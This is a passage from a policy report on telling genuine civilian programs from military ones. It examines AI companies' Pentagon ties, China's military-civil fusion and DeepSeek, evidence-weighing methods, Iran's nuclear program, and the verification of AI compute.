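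Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, argued that democracies should use AI for national defense except in ways that would make them "more like our autocratic adversaries", a limit he soon defended against the Pentagon. Anyone who applied to work at Anthropic or bought its products could have read these essays first. On this view, the medical benefits are part of the same plan as military strength, not a disguise for it, because Amodei thinks that autocracies might otherwise get powerful AI first and use it to dominate everyone else.

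The 2026 dispute supports this reading because Anthropic acted closely in line with what Amodei had written. The company kept supplying the military and refused the two uses that he thought would damage democracy. But readers can learn little about what a particular customer is doing from an essay about democracies in general. Nothing Amodei published explained how Maven used Claude, and he himself said he did not know Claude's role in the Minab strike.

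OpenAI and Meta fit this interpretation less well. Both publicly acknowledged their military partnerships, but OpenAI mainly emphasized administration and health care when describing its Pentagon contract. Meta's main argument for open models was that they would spread opportunity, though in November 2024 it said they would also strengthen American security.

### National security as a commercial argument

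The companies may also use national security chiefly to argue for things they want for commercial reasons. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centers over four years. They said it would create jobs and provide "a strategic capability to protect the national security of America and its allies". The planned investment was 2,500 times the maximum value of OpenAI's Pentagon contract, so military sales could not have been the main reason to build the data centers.

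Two months later OpenAI asked the White House to protect its ability to train models on copyrighted material. It warned that if Chinese developers could use such data and American companies could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". A company can more easily ask for weaker copyright protection, faster permits for power plants or freedom from state regulation if it says these are necessary to stay ahead of China, because that argument can appeal to officials who have little interest in its profits.

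This is close to a reverse justification. Companies would value a defense relationship that brings in only about 2 percent of their revenue because the Pentagon's trust makes it easier for them to claim that the country's security depends on their success.

Still, an argument that serves a company's interests can also be correct. Data centers that run chatbots can run military models too, and the Pentagon's efforts to replace Claude suggest that it wanted more than a symbolic relationship. The commercial explanation also doesn't fit Anthropic well. A company that cared only about using national security to win favors would have had good reason to accept the Pentagon's terms in February 2026. Anthropic had promised to strengthen national security and had already given up most of its restrictions, but keeping the last two led the government to label it a national security threat.

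## China's military-civil fusion in AI

American AI companies often defend their military work by pointing to competition with China. The Chinese government openly plans to use civilian technology to strengthen its armed forces, a policy it calls *military-civil fusion*. Foreign critics cite the policy as a reason to distrust any Chinese AI company, while Chinese officials describe their country's AI as a benefit to the whole world.

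### What the policy is for

Military-civil fusion grew out of an older policy that mainly moved resources from the military to the civilian economy. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms companies to make civilian goods, hoping to help the economy and make the companies more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made it a central part of his defense policy, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a study by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Early in Xi's rule, the Communist Party called for guiding "superior private enterprises" into military research, production and maintenance. In 2017 Xi became head of a new commission to oversee the policy.

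The stated aim of military-civil fusion is an "integrated national strategic system" that strengthens the armed forces and the economy together. The government wants the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to have access to the best civilian technology. It also wants private companies to compete for defense contracts, because the state-owned arms industry has long been inefficient.

The Chinese government's 2017 AI plan called for technology to move in both directions between the civilian and military sectors. Civilian researchers were to join major defense projects, and AI was to support military command, simulation and equipment. Defense laboratories were to pass their AI technology on to civilian users.

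McFaul and colleagues give two examples of military-civil fusion. China Electronics Technology Group (CETC), a state-owned maker of military radar, has hundreds of commercial subsidiaries. Sichuan Tengden, a drone company founded in 2016 by a former designer of fighter aircraft, received large investments from two regional governments and sold a combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force. The sale was one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete system of this kind.

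### AI Plus and China's offer to other countries

In August 2025 China's cabinet published a plan called AI Plus that is almost entirely about civilian life. The State Council (2025) listed six fields for AI: science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. Its examples include crop breeding, medical diagnosis and care for the elderly. Its targets for adoption of smart devices and AI agents are more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030.

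Defense is not one of the six fields, though a passage on public safety calls for greater ability to use AI in "maintaining and shaping national security". The omission is weak evidence of concealment, since a plan for the civilian economy would probably leave military programs to other documents. The civilian effort also appears to be real. Under a follow-on plan for factories, translated by CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, officials are to select 1,000 "benchmark enterprises".

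China describes AI to foreign audiences as an "international public good", a phrase from AI Plus that the state broadcaster CGTN repeated in *China unveils roadmap for AI integration across the economy* (2025). The State Council wants the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI, and promises to help countries in the Global South develop their own. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on such help, with more than 140 cosponsors. A year later China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, Chinese diplomats urged countries to develop it prudently and not to seek absolute military advantage.

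Cheap or free AI can also bring China influence, as American reactors and training did for the United States under Atoms for Peace. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", so that foreign users come to depend on Chinese technology. This suggests a commercial and political motive for sharing AI, but not a military one, and the researchers may not have been speaking for the government. Chan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban* that Beijing proposed restrictions in October 2026 on exports of some advanced models, which are difficult to reconcile with calling AI a public good.

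### Who sells AI to the Chinese military

The PLA publishes some of its contracts, so researchers can check who supplies it. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 award notices for AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024. They searched procurement documents for Chinese keywords, then classified each match separately with a longer keyword list and an OpenAI model. A person decided when the two methods disagreed. Their broad definition of AI included drones, virtual reality and data processing, but excluded medical systems.

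In all, 1,560 organizations won at least one contract. The researchers looked more closely at the 338 that won two or more:

| Type of supplier | Number | Total disclosed value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

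Companies that reported no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but received only about 26 percent of the disclosed money. State-owned companies received about 63 percent, and one of them, CETC, won 90 contracts. The supply base therefore looks much more diverse by number of contracts than by value.

Many of the 243 companies are also not civilian in the ordinary sense. McFaul and colleagues call them "nontraditional vendors", which means only that they do not report being state-owned. Tengden is one of them. Another, Beijing Magicode, sells combat simulators and has its offices in a military-civil fusion industrial park. At least 208 of the 243 have less than $10 million in registered capital, the amount shareholders have committed to invest. They look more like small specialist contractors than consumer AI companies that the army has recruited.

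Some universities with few known military links also appear in the data. East China Normal University won five contracts, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles navigate. An Australian database of Chinese universities had rated East China Normal's defense links as low risk.

The study has large gaps. It covers no classified contracts, some notices from early 2023 are missing, and about a quarter of the notices give no price. The disclosed contracts total $535.5 million over two years, while China's military budget is several hundred billion dollars a year. The sample contains only organizations that sought military work, so it cannot show what share of China's AI companies seek it. McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether military-civil fusion caused the pattern they found.

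A second CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), used more than 9,000 requests for proposals from the same two years to identify what the PLA wanted to buy. The PLA asked for systems to detect American ships, make deepfakes, and control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. None of the requests the study examined was for a major weapons system. Most had small budgets, and many gave suppliers only three to six months, which suggests experiments and prototypes.

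The requests do not show whether anyone delivered a working product. They are no longer online, and the researchers withheld references to individual documents because of their sensitivity, so outsiders cannot easily check the quotations. In an earlier study, CSET judged that the PLA was spending roughly as much on AI as the US military, but that comparison dates from 2021.

### The case against DeepSeek

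DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, became famous in early 2025 for capable, inexpensive AI models that anyone can download. That June, an unnamed senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue. The official said the company appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and related organizations.

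A year later, US officials considered adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign organizations that the government sees as security risks. A panel from several agencies approved the move, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

The best public evidence is a set of purchasing notices in the joint House report. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes several of them:

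- In January 2026 the PLA sought servers for a command information system that would support work with DeepSeek and Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba.
- In May it asked for comments on a project to develop software and AI agents with four Chinese model families, including DeepSeek's, on a network with no internet connection.
- A notice of 2 July called for DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records and assist with clinical decisions.
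- A notice of 10 July named DeepSeek for a cyber training range, where it was to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

These notices are good evidence that the Chinese military wants to use DeepSeek's models, including for hacking exercises, but much weaker evidence that DeepSeek has helped it. DeepSeek publishes its models' *weights*, the numerical values learned in training, so the PLA can run the models on its own computers without asking the company. The House investigators found American businesses doing much the same with Chinese models. Airbnb uses customized versions of Qwen for customer support and told the investigators that it had neither paid a Chinese developer nor signed an agreement with one.

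Chinese military researchers have used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defense systems, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, carried by AsiaOne in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). This does not mean that either company willingly supplied the PLA.

The dispute is therefore over the word "willingly". A contract naming DeepSeek as the seller, or records of its engineers adapting a model for a military unit, would support the word. US officials may have such evidence, but they have not published it. The House report does include evidence of direct contact for another developer, Zhipu. People associated with a PLA cyber unit visited its Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had only "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between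 the unit and the company, and did not say what the visitors discussed.

The United States gave a different reason when it did act against DeepSeek. A Department of Homeland Security order, dated July 2026 and made public in October, told civilian agencies to remove the company's products. Chan reports that the concerns included DeepSeek's servers in China and the possibility that Chinese authorities could obtain sensitive American data. Those concerns are grounds for keeping government data from DeepSeek regardless of its relationship with the PLA.

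DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the ban. China's Foreign Ministry objected to the American policy, saying it opposed "overstretching of the concept of national security" and would protect the rights of Chinese companies. Its reply did not address whether DeepSeek has worked with the military.

### Is every Chinese AI company a potential military supplier?

Many American officials and analysts think China's civilian AI sector helps build its military capacity. *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy* (Lee, 2025) describes a "whole-of-society approach" that brings civilian industries and universities into military modernization. In June 2026, the Pentagon's list of companies that it says support the Chinese military grew to 188 and included Alibaba and Baidu (Stan, 2026, *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*).

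Chinese law partly supports this view. The 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organizations and citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work, and a Chinese company has no independent court in which to challenge an order to cooperate. In the United States, by contrast, Anthropic refused two military uses of its model and challenged the government's punishment in court, with mixed results.

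The Chinese government can compel AI companies to work for the PLA, but that isn't evidence that it routinely does. It may rarely need to, because so many companies want the business. In the CSET data, 3,789 organizations bid for AI-related contracts. Winning a public contract can lead to private ones with higher profit margins, and registered military suppliers can receive subsidies. The Decoder also mentions tax incentives for companies that adapt civilian products for military use.

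Other researchers think outsiders exaggerate the policy. An article from the Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2021) accepts that the concerns are legitimate but says Americans often misunderstand military-civil fusion. For example, the first Trump administration tried to ban TikTok partly for being an "active" participant in it, yet offered little evidence of harm to national security. Elsa Kania, one of the researchers behind the article, still told a congressional commission two years later that the policy was a "consequential component" of China's strategy to overtake the United States (Kania, 2023, *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*). She evidently thinks the policy matters a great deal, but not that every company takes part in it.

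The policy has also had uneven results. State-owned companies are still protected from competition for major weapons, and many PLA requests exclude companies less than three years old, which keeps out some of the startups the policy is meant to attract. But McFaul and colleagues found that private companies won 61 percent of the contracts they bid on, close to the 63 percent for state-owned companies. That comparison may be misleading because the contract notices name only the three most competitive bidders.

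Much of China's military-civil fusion resembles American practice. The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States* makes the connection in its title, and the Pentagon buys AI from companies that built it for civilian customers. The main difference is how much freedom a company has to refuse, though this is a matter of degree, since Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic.

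The PLA can probably use almost any Chinese AI model whose weights are public, and a company would find it very hard to refuse a direct order. The developer's intentions make little difference to the capacity the PLA gains from an open model. The claim that every civilian AI company is effectively part of the Chinese military is less convincing, because it goes well beyond the procurement evidence.

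### An open policy with some hidden dealings

Military-civil fusion is much closer to declared dual use than to a cover story, because anyone who reads Chinese could learn that the government wanted civilian AI to serve the armed forces. China's leaders announced the policy, and officials put its name on industrial parks. The president of Shanghai Jiao Tong University promoted the school's contribution in a 2022 speech. The PLA advertised for suppliers on the open internet because it wanted companies that had never worked for it to apply. The Soviet leadership, by contrast, created Biopreparat by secret decree and gave its staff false explanations of their work.

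Concealment is more common in individual transactions. Contract titles often refer to "a certain type" of drone without naming it. CNAS acknowledges several cases in which Chinese firms obtained sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the armed forces. A foreign university or supplier may therefore know about the national policy but not what its own partner is doing.

Ownership can be hard to trace too. The speech-recognition company iFlytek has been on the US Entity List since 2019. It reportedly sold its shares in iFlytek Digital in 2021, but McFaul and colleagues cite reports that the new owners were ultimately iFlytek executives. iFlytek Digital later won 20 of the PLA contracts in their data, more than any other company that did not report state ownership.

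The Chinese government has used the term "military-civil fusion" less often in public in recent years, though its goals for the defense industry have not changed. McFaul and colleagues say the reasons are unclear. Foreign sanctions may be one reason, because a company that advertises its military work now risks losing access to American chips, investors and research partners.

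## Telling civilian investment from legitimizing rhetoric

China's policy of military-civil fusion is public, yet outsiders often cannot tell what a particular Chinese company does for the army. The same problem arises with any program whose sponsors promise civilian benefits. Promises are easy to make, and officials with very different aims can make identical ones. Budgets, designs and purchases are better evidence because they are harder to arrange for show, though each can mislead.

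### Six tests

If a program keeps its funding after its civilian customers have gone, someone probably values it for another reason. Plowshare, by contrast, wound down once it had little prospect of digging canals or selling gas, whatever its promoters wanted in 1957. The loss of a military customer can be just as informative. Calder Hall went on generating electricity for eight years after Britain stopped making plutonium for weapons, so by then the electricity was worth having for its own sake. But governments also keep paying for civilian projects that have failed commercially, to protect jobs or avoid embarrassment. Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, was not a covert military project, yet the two governments went on building it after nearly every foreign airline had dropped its plans to buy it.

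A design suggests a military purpose if it sacrifices civilian performance for military performance, as Calder Hall's short early fuel cycles did. But a civilian project can also use military technology because engineers reuse what they have. North Korea built its Unha rocket with missile engines, but a country that wanted only satellites might have done the same if it had no other engines.

Whoever controls the budget and staff is likely to prevail when the civilian and military aims conflict. Generals ran Biopreparat, and in Iraq Hussein Kamel approved money for Al Hakam himself, outside the ordinary budget. But militaries also run many civilian projects. The US Army Corps of Engineers builds dams and maintains harbors, mainly because Congress gave it the job long ago.

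Investigators can compare the quantity of materials with what civilian users need, as UN inspectors did with Iraq's growth medium. That comparison was more persuasive than the soil sample from Al-Shifa because it concerned quantities. Even a large surplus can be innocent, since a buyer who expects sanctions may stockpile and planners often overestimate demand.

Refusing inspection is suspicious but not conclusive, because an honest owner may want to protect trade secrets or unrelated military work, or may fear that inspectors' reports will help an enemy choose targets. Accepting inspection isn't conclusive either, since Biopreparat admitted British and American visitors in 1991 after cleaning its tanks.

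Internal papers are usually the best evidence of intention, because officials write them for colleagues who will act on them. They can still mislead when the writer is asking for money. Someone who read only DARPA's plans for Strategic Computing would have thought Robert Kahn cared mainly about tanks and fighter pilots. Some papers are contingency plans that nobody meant to carry out, and a hostile government can forge others.

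### Putting the evidence together

Since each test can point the wrong way, an observer needs a method for combining several of them. The standard method starts with *prior odds*, the odds of a military purpose before looking at the evidence. Each piece of evidence then has a *likelihood ratio*, which is how probable that evidence would be if the program were military, divided by how probable it would be if the program were civilian. Multiplying gives the new odds:

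posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio 1 × likelihood ratio 2 × …

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of a military purpose start at 1 to 4, or 20 percent. The head of the program gives a speech about cheap electricity. A sponsor with either purpose would give that speech, so its ratio is 1 and the odds do not move. The program then refuses inspection, which is three times as likely for a military program as for a civilian one, and it keeps its funding without any customers, which is four times as likely. The result is

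1/4 × 1 × 3 × 4 = 3

or odds of 3 to 1, a probability of 75 percent.

The answer depends heavily on the prior odds. Fuhrmann and Tkach's count of 10 nuclear arsenals among 31 countries able to build a bomb would put them at about 1 to 2. The same evidence would then raise the odds to 6 to 1, a probability of 86 percent. Analysts who agree on every fact about a case can therefore reach different conclusions if they base their prior odds on different groups of countries.

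Multiplication is also valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent once the purpose is known, and they often have a common cause. For example, one civilian program in five might belong to a government that fears foreign attack or an embargo, and so both keeps inspectors out and pays for its own plant whether or not the plant has customers. The other four would do neither.

| | If military | If civilian | Likelihood ratio |
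|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses inspection | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Keeps funding without customers | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Does both, if the two are unrelated | 48% | 4% | 12 |
| Does both, if fear explains both in civilian programs | 48% | 20% | 2.4 |

The separate ratios have not changed, but their combined value falls from 12 to 2.4, which lowers the probability of a military purpose from 75 percent to 37.5 percent. In this extreme case, an analyst who already knows about the refused inspection learns almost nothing from the missing customers. The analyst should ask how surprising each new fact would be given the facts already counted. For example, ten newspaper reports that all rely on one defector should count as one report.

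A more basic mistake is to consider only two purposes, an honest civilian program and a pure cover story. Suppose a reactor has real customers for its electricity, and a secret paper sets a military requirement for its plutonium. Say the chance of finding real customers is 80 percent if the program is honest and 10 percent if it is a cover story, while the chance of finding the secret paper is 5 percent if the program is honest and 50 percent if it is a cover story. The likelihood ratios of cover story to honest program are then 1/8 for the customers and 10 for the paper. These nearly cancel, so the observer is about as uncertain as before.

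But a program with both purposes would probably have both the customers and the secret paper. If it has an 80 percent chance of having the customers and a 50 percent chance of having the secret paper, and all three explanations start out equally likely, then the probability that it has both purposes is about 82 percent, compared with 10 percent for the cover story and 8 percent for the purely civilian program. An observer who considered only the last two explanations would have kept arguing over whether to discount the customers or the secret paper.

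A program can serve both civilian and military purposes even if the government has not decided whether it wants a weapon. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, use the political scientist Vipin Narang's term *hedging* for building advanced nuclear capability under the legal cover of a civilian program while putting off that decision. They contrast it with hiding, in which a state seeks a weapon in secret, and sprinting, in which it does so openly. Because a hedging state has not made the decision, it may have no weapons plan for foreign intelligence to find.

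### When a signal is costly enough to believe

A civilian builder under suspicion can try to do something that a military builder would find too expensive to imitate. Economists call this a *costly signal*. It separates the two kinds of builder when

cost to a civilian builder < benefit to that builder of being believed

cost to a military builder > benefit to that builder of being believed

For example, suppose either builder would gain 10 units from being believed, because sanctions would end. Under continuous inspection, the civilian builder would lose 3 units in time and trade secrets, while the military builder would lose 20 because it would have to stop its secret work. The civilian builder would accept inspection and the military builder would refuse, so an observer could tell them apart. If both instead spent 3 units on a medical research center, each would gain 7 units overall, and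 the observer could not tell them apart. Even an expensive civilian gesture is therefore convincing only if a military builder would lose much more by making it than a civilian builder would.

The civilian and military builders may respond to inspection in the same way. If inspectors must announce visits months ahead, the military builder can remove evidence before they arrive, so its loss from accepting inspection falls below 10 and it accepts too. If the civilian builder thinks the inspectors' findings might guide an air strike, its loss from accepting could rise to 12, and then neither builder will let them in.

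West Germany weighed these costs in the 1960s, when diplomats were negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Vaynman and Volpe write that officials in Bonn worried that the Soviet Union would use International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors for industrial espionage. But they also saw that inspections would let Moscow confirm that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which would give the Soviet Union less reason to attack. West Germany joined the treaty even though it had a valuable nuclear industry to protect.

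### Iran's enrichment program

All six tests have been applied to Iran's enrichment program, but its purpose is still disputed after more than 20 years. Iran ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 and agreed to comprehensive safeguards in 1974, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026). It promised to declare all its nuclear material and has always described the program as peaceful.

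Iran fares worst when its nuclear material is compared with civilian demand. Most power reactors use uranium containing up to about 5 percent uranium-235, and the research reactor in Tehran uses 20 percent. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that by June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent. No other treaty member without nuclear weapons has produced such material. If enriched further, it would be enough for about ten bombs by the agency's usual yardstick.

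Enriching uranium to 60 percent takes nearly all the work needed to reach weapon grade, which is about 90 percent. Natural uranium contains about 140 kilograms of uranium-238 for each kilogram of uranium-235. Centrifuges have removed all but 19 of those kilograms by 5 percent enrichment, and all but two-thirds of a kilogram by 60 percent.

Iran has had few civilian uses for a stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Its one operating power station, Bushehr, runs on fuel from Russia, and the medical isotopes Iran has said it wanted the uranium for need only small quantities. Iran's wish to enrich uranium at home is easier to understand. In the 1970s it bought a share in a French-led enrichment company, and after the 1979 revolution it never received any of the uranium. Fear of another cutoff could explain why Iran would build a plant to make reactor fuel, but not why it would enrich to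 60 percent.

Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent in April 2021, days after an explosion at its Natanz plant and almost three years after the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal. The timing suggests that Iran wanted a bargaining chip. That would be neither a civilian purpose nor a decision to build a bomb, though the enrichment would give Iran leverage only because other governments feared a bomb.

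In an official reply to the IAEA, Iran argued that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not prohibit 60 percent enrichment and that the agency was fully monitoring the stockpile. Iran was right about the treaty, which sets no limit on enrichment. But the dispute was about why Iran had made the uranium, and monitoring could only establish where it was.

#### What the 2015 assessment found

Most of the evidence on control and internal papers concerns an earlier period. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) concluded that Iran had carried out coordinated work relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. Some activities continued afterward without coordination, but the agency had no credible indications of any after 2009. It found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition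 of certain skills, and it found no credible sign that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material to the work.

According to information given to the International Atomic Energy Agency, Iran's suspected nuclear weapons work started in the late 1980s at a physics research center and later moved to the AMAD Plan, led by Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. Iran denied that the plan existed as part of a weapons program, although it confirmed much of what the agency knew about the organizations involved. A defense ministry's work on explosives is more suspicious when the same structure covers most of the steps needed for a bomb, though such work is not suspicious by itself.

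Some of Iran's innocent explanations for its detonator work held up better than others. Between 2000 and 2003 it developed detonators that could fire several charges within a millionth of a second of each other, as an implosion bomb requires. Iran said it had wanted safer detonators after a series of accidents, and gave the agency a list of five. The agency found that the dates did not fit and that the accidents had nothing to do with the detonator program. Iran later listed six more accidents from the right period, though at least one did not seem to involve a detonator. It also said its oil industry needed such devices to cut pipe in deep wells, and the agency accepted that this was consistent with industry practice. The detonators alone therefore don't show whether the program was civilian or military. The first list of accidents is more damaging, because Iran should not have needed an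 explanation with the wrong dates if the program was innocent.

The International Atomic Energy Agency suspected that a building at Iran's Parchin military site had held a steel chamber for explosive tests. Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives. Soil and surface samples turned up none of the compounds that long-term storage would have left, and satellite images supported the presence of a large cylinder there in 2000. When the agency's director visited in September 2015, he saw no chamber. But Iran had replaced part of the roof, rebuilt walls, demolished five nearby structures and scraped the ground after the agency first asked for access in February 2012, so the chamber's absence in 2015 was weak evidence about whether one had been there earlier.

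Documents supplied by other governments described Iranian work in 2002 and 2003 on fitting a new spherical payload into the Shahab-3 missile. The agency visited two of the workshops named in the documents and found that their equipment matched the descriptions. The visits made the documents more credible but did not prove that anyone at the workshops had built warhead parts, since a forger with good intelligence could have described real workshops.

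*Questions Remain in "Final" Report on Iran's Alleged Weapons Work*, by the research group Iran Watch, complains that the agency merely repeated its evidence from 2011 on most of the 12 issues. That is fair for several of them, such as the work on fuzes. For some, the agency said it had received nothing new.

#### Later findings and the bombed sites

In a May 2025 report quoted in The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025), the IAEA concluded that three undeclared locations had been part of a "structured nuclear program" until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material. Iran had kept material or contaminated equipment from the program at a fourth site until 2018. Iran replied that its security services had found signs of sabotage at the contaminated locations. On 12 June 2025 the agency's governing board found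 Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement.

The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) emphasizes that the IAEA now considered the four sites directly connected. That strengthens the case for a single organized program. It also means an analyst should not multiply four likelihood ratios, one for each site, as if the sites were unrelated.

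Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Since then, Iran's refusals of inspection have been much harder to interpret. In a letter of 2 February 2026, Iran called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" and cited its security. Later that month, the agency said Iran had let inspectors into every undamaged facility at least once, apart from an unfinished power station, Newsday reported. Iran has kept them out of the bombed ones. A government would do this if it feared that inspections would help the next air strike, but also if it wanted to hide uranium, because most of the sensitive material was at the bombed sites.

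The case of Iran's new enrichment plant at Isfahan is harder to explain by fear alone. Iran had declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing started. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026). The agency had offered to examine the design at an office in Tehran, which would have exposed much less than a visit. Six days after that report, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026).

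Iran once gave some evidence of civilian intent. In December 2015, under the nuclear deal, it shipped about 11 metric tons of low-enriched uranium to Russia. This would have set back a state racing toward a bomb much more than one that wanted reactor fuel. But Iran kept its centrifuges and could rebuild the stockpile, so a state that wanted to keep the option of building a bomb later could have made the shipment too.

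Of the three explanations, the evidence best supports a civilian program alongside a weapons project until 2003, followed by a long period of hedging. A purely civilian program is very hard to reconcile with the weapons work before 2003, and a pure cover story does not fit the power station or the research reactors, which have real uses. This conclusion does not cover what Iran has done with its uranium since June 2025, which no one outside the country has been able to check.

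### Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone"

Inspectors in Iran had something physical to count. To find out when states can agree on inspections, Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapons platforms, from early firearms to cyber weapons. Because some changed character over time, they counted 29 episodes. They rated each episode for distinguishability and integration, and recorded what happened when governments tried to limit the technology.

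When distinguishability is low, states need intrusive inspections to detect cheating, and those inspections reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement if integration is also high. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the *dead zone*.

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Long-range rockets after 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Nuclear and chemical technology: agreements with intrusive inspections |
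| Many uses | Warships and aircraft: agreements that relied on spying or limited inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites after 1970: almost no agreements |

The dead zone contains five episodes. Only one, biotechnology after 1953, produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no means of verification. The nuclear case differs because reactors and enrichment plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, even though their civilian and military uses are hard to distinguish. Inspectors can therefore see everything in a nuclear plant and learn little about tanks or aircraft.

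A technology can move into or out of the dead zone. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles but wanted to inspect both missile and space-launch sites, because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and pads for both. The Soviets refused. By the early 1970s they were putting missiles in underground silos and launching larger civilian rockets from separate sites. American intelligence could now tell the missiles from the civilian rockets, so the United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

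Satellites, by contrast, became harder to classify as civilian or military. Their purposes were fairly obvious in the early years, but by the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the US Space Shuttle, which the Americans considered civilian but could not find a way to prove harmless.

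Vaynman and Volpe rate 23 of the 29 episodes as strong support for their theory and five as neutral. They graded the cases themselves, and knowing the outcome can influence how a researcher describes a technology. Some results also have simpler explanations. For example, no treaty limits motor vehicles, but probably few governments ever wanted one. The rocket and satellite histories are more convincing than the overall count because in each, the technology changed while the two rivals stayed the same.

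They expect AI to fall in the dead zone. The signs that a system is military would lie inside its code, and governments would hesitate to open that code because so many other systems depend on similar software. This is a forecast, and their data contain no AI episode. The forecast concerns treaties, but anyone checking a developer's claim that its work is civilian faces the same two difficulties.

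### What could be measured for AI

The available numbers on AI developers are mostly about revenue, which does not show how much the armed forces use the models or for what. Four other measurements would come closer to the tests:

| Measurement | What it could reveal | Innocent explanation for a worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of computing time spent on military work | How large the military program is | Much of it could be logistics or medical research |
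| Number and type of classified deployments | Which military organizations depend on the model | Staff on classified networks also write routine memos |
| Training on military data or tasks | Whether the developer adapted the model for the armed forces | The training could be for cyber defense, or to make the model refuse |
| Contract terms | Who decides on permitted uses, and whether the developer can refuse | Lawyers often ask for broader rights than the customer will use |

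Contract terms, which correspond to the test of control, are the easiest to examine because the documents already exist and a court or journalist can obtain them. When a contract lets the customer override the developer's rules, the developer's stated intentions offer little protection, even if the customer has never used that right.

How a model was trained is the closest thing to a test of what it was designed for. If a developer trained a model on radar images and accepted worse ordinary writing and programming as a result, that would suggest a military purpose. But the developer can usually avoid this tradeoff by copying the finished model and giving only the copy extra training, while civilian customers keep the original. Only someone with access to the training records would notice the extra training.

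Computing time is more physical, since large training runs need thousands of advanced chips and the power and cooling to run them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogs 28 ways to check limits on AI research, some aimed at secret projects and others at how known chips are used. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to check where an exported chip is. Trusted servers at known places send the chip a message and time the reply. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply comes back within 5 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 500 kilometers away. This would expose a chip smuggled to another continent, but it would not show whether a chip belonged to a hospital or to an army in the same city.

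Most of these proposals are meant to enforce export controls or a limit on AI development. They focus on how much computing someone is doing and where, which is easier to establish than what it is for.

### Monitoring that reveals too much

Better instruments may not solve the problem. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every AI training run above a certain size. To check a declaration, monitors might need to know how many chips a data center has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The monitors could also use the same data to learn how quickly the country could mobilize its computers in a crisis, which sites support national security work, and how a leading laboratory organizes its most valuable process.

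Daley warns mainly that improvements can make this worse. AI can help monitors find a prohibited training run, but it also helps them infer secrets from records that seemed harmless, including ones collected years earlier. A government that expects this will hand over less. The other side then has more doubts and asks for more access, which increases the fear of spying.

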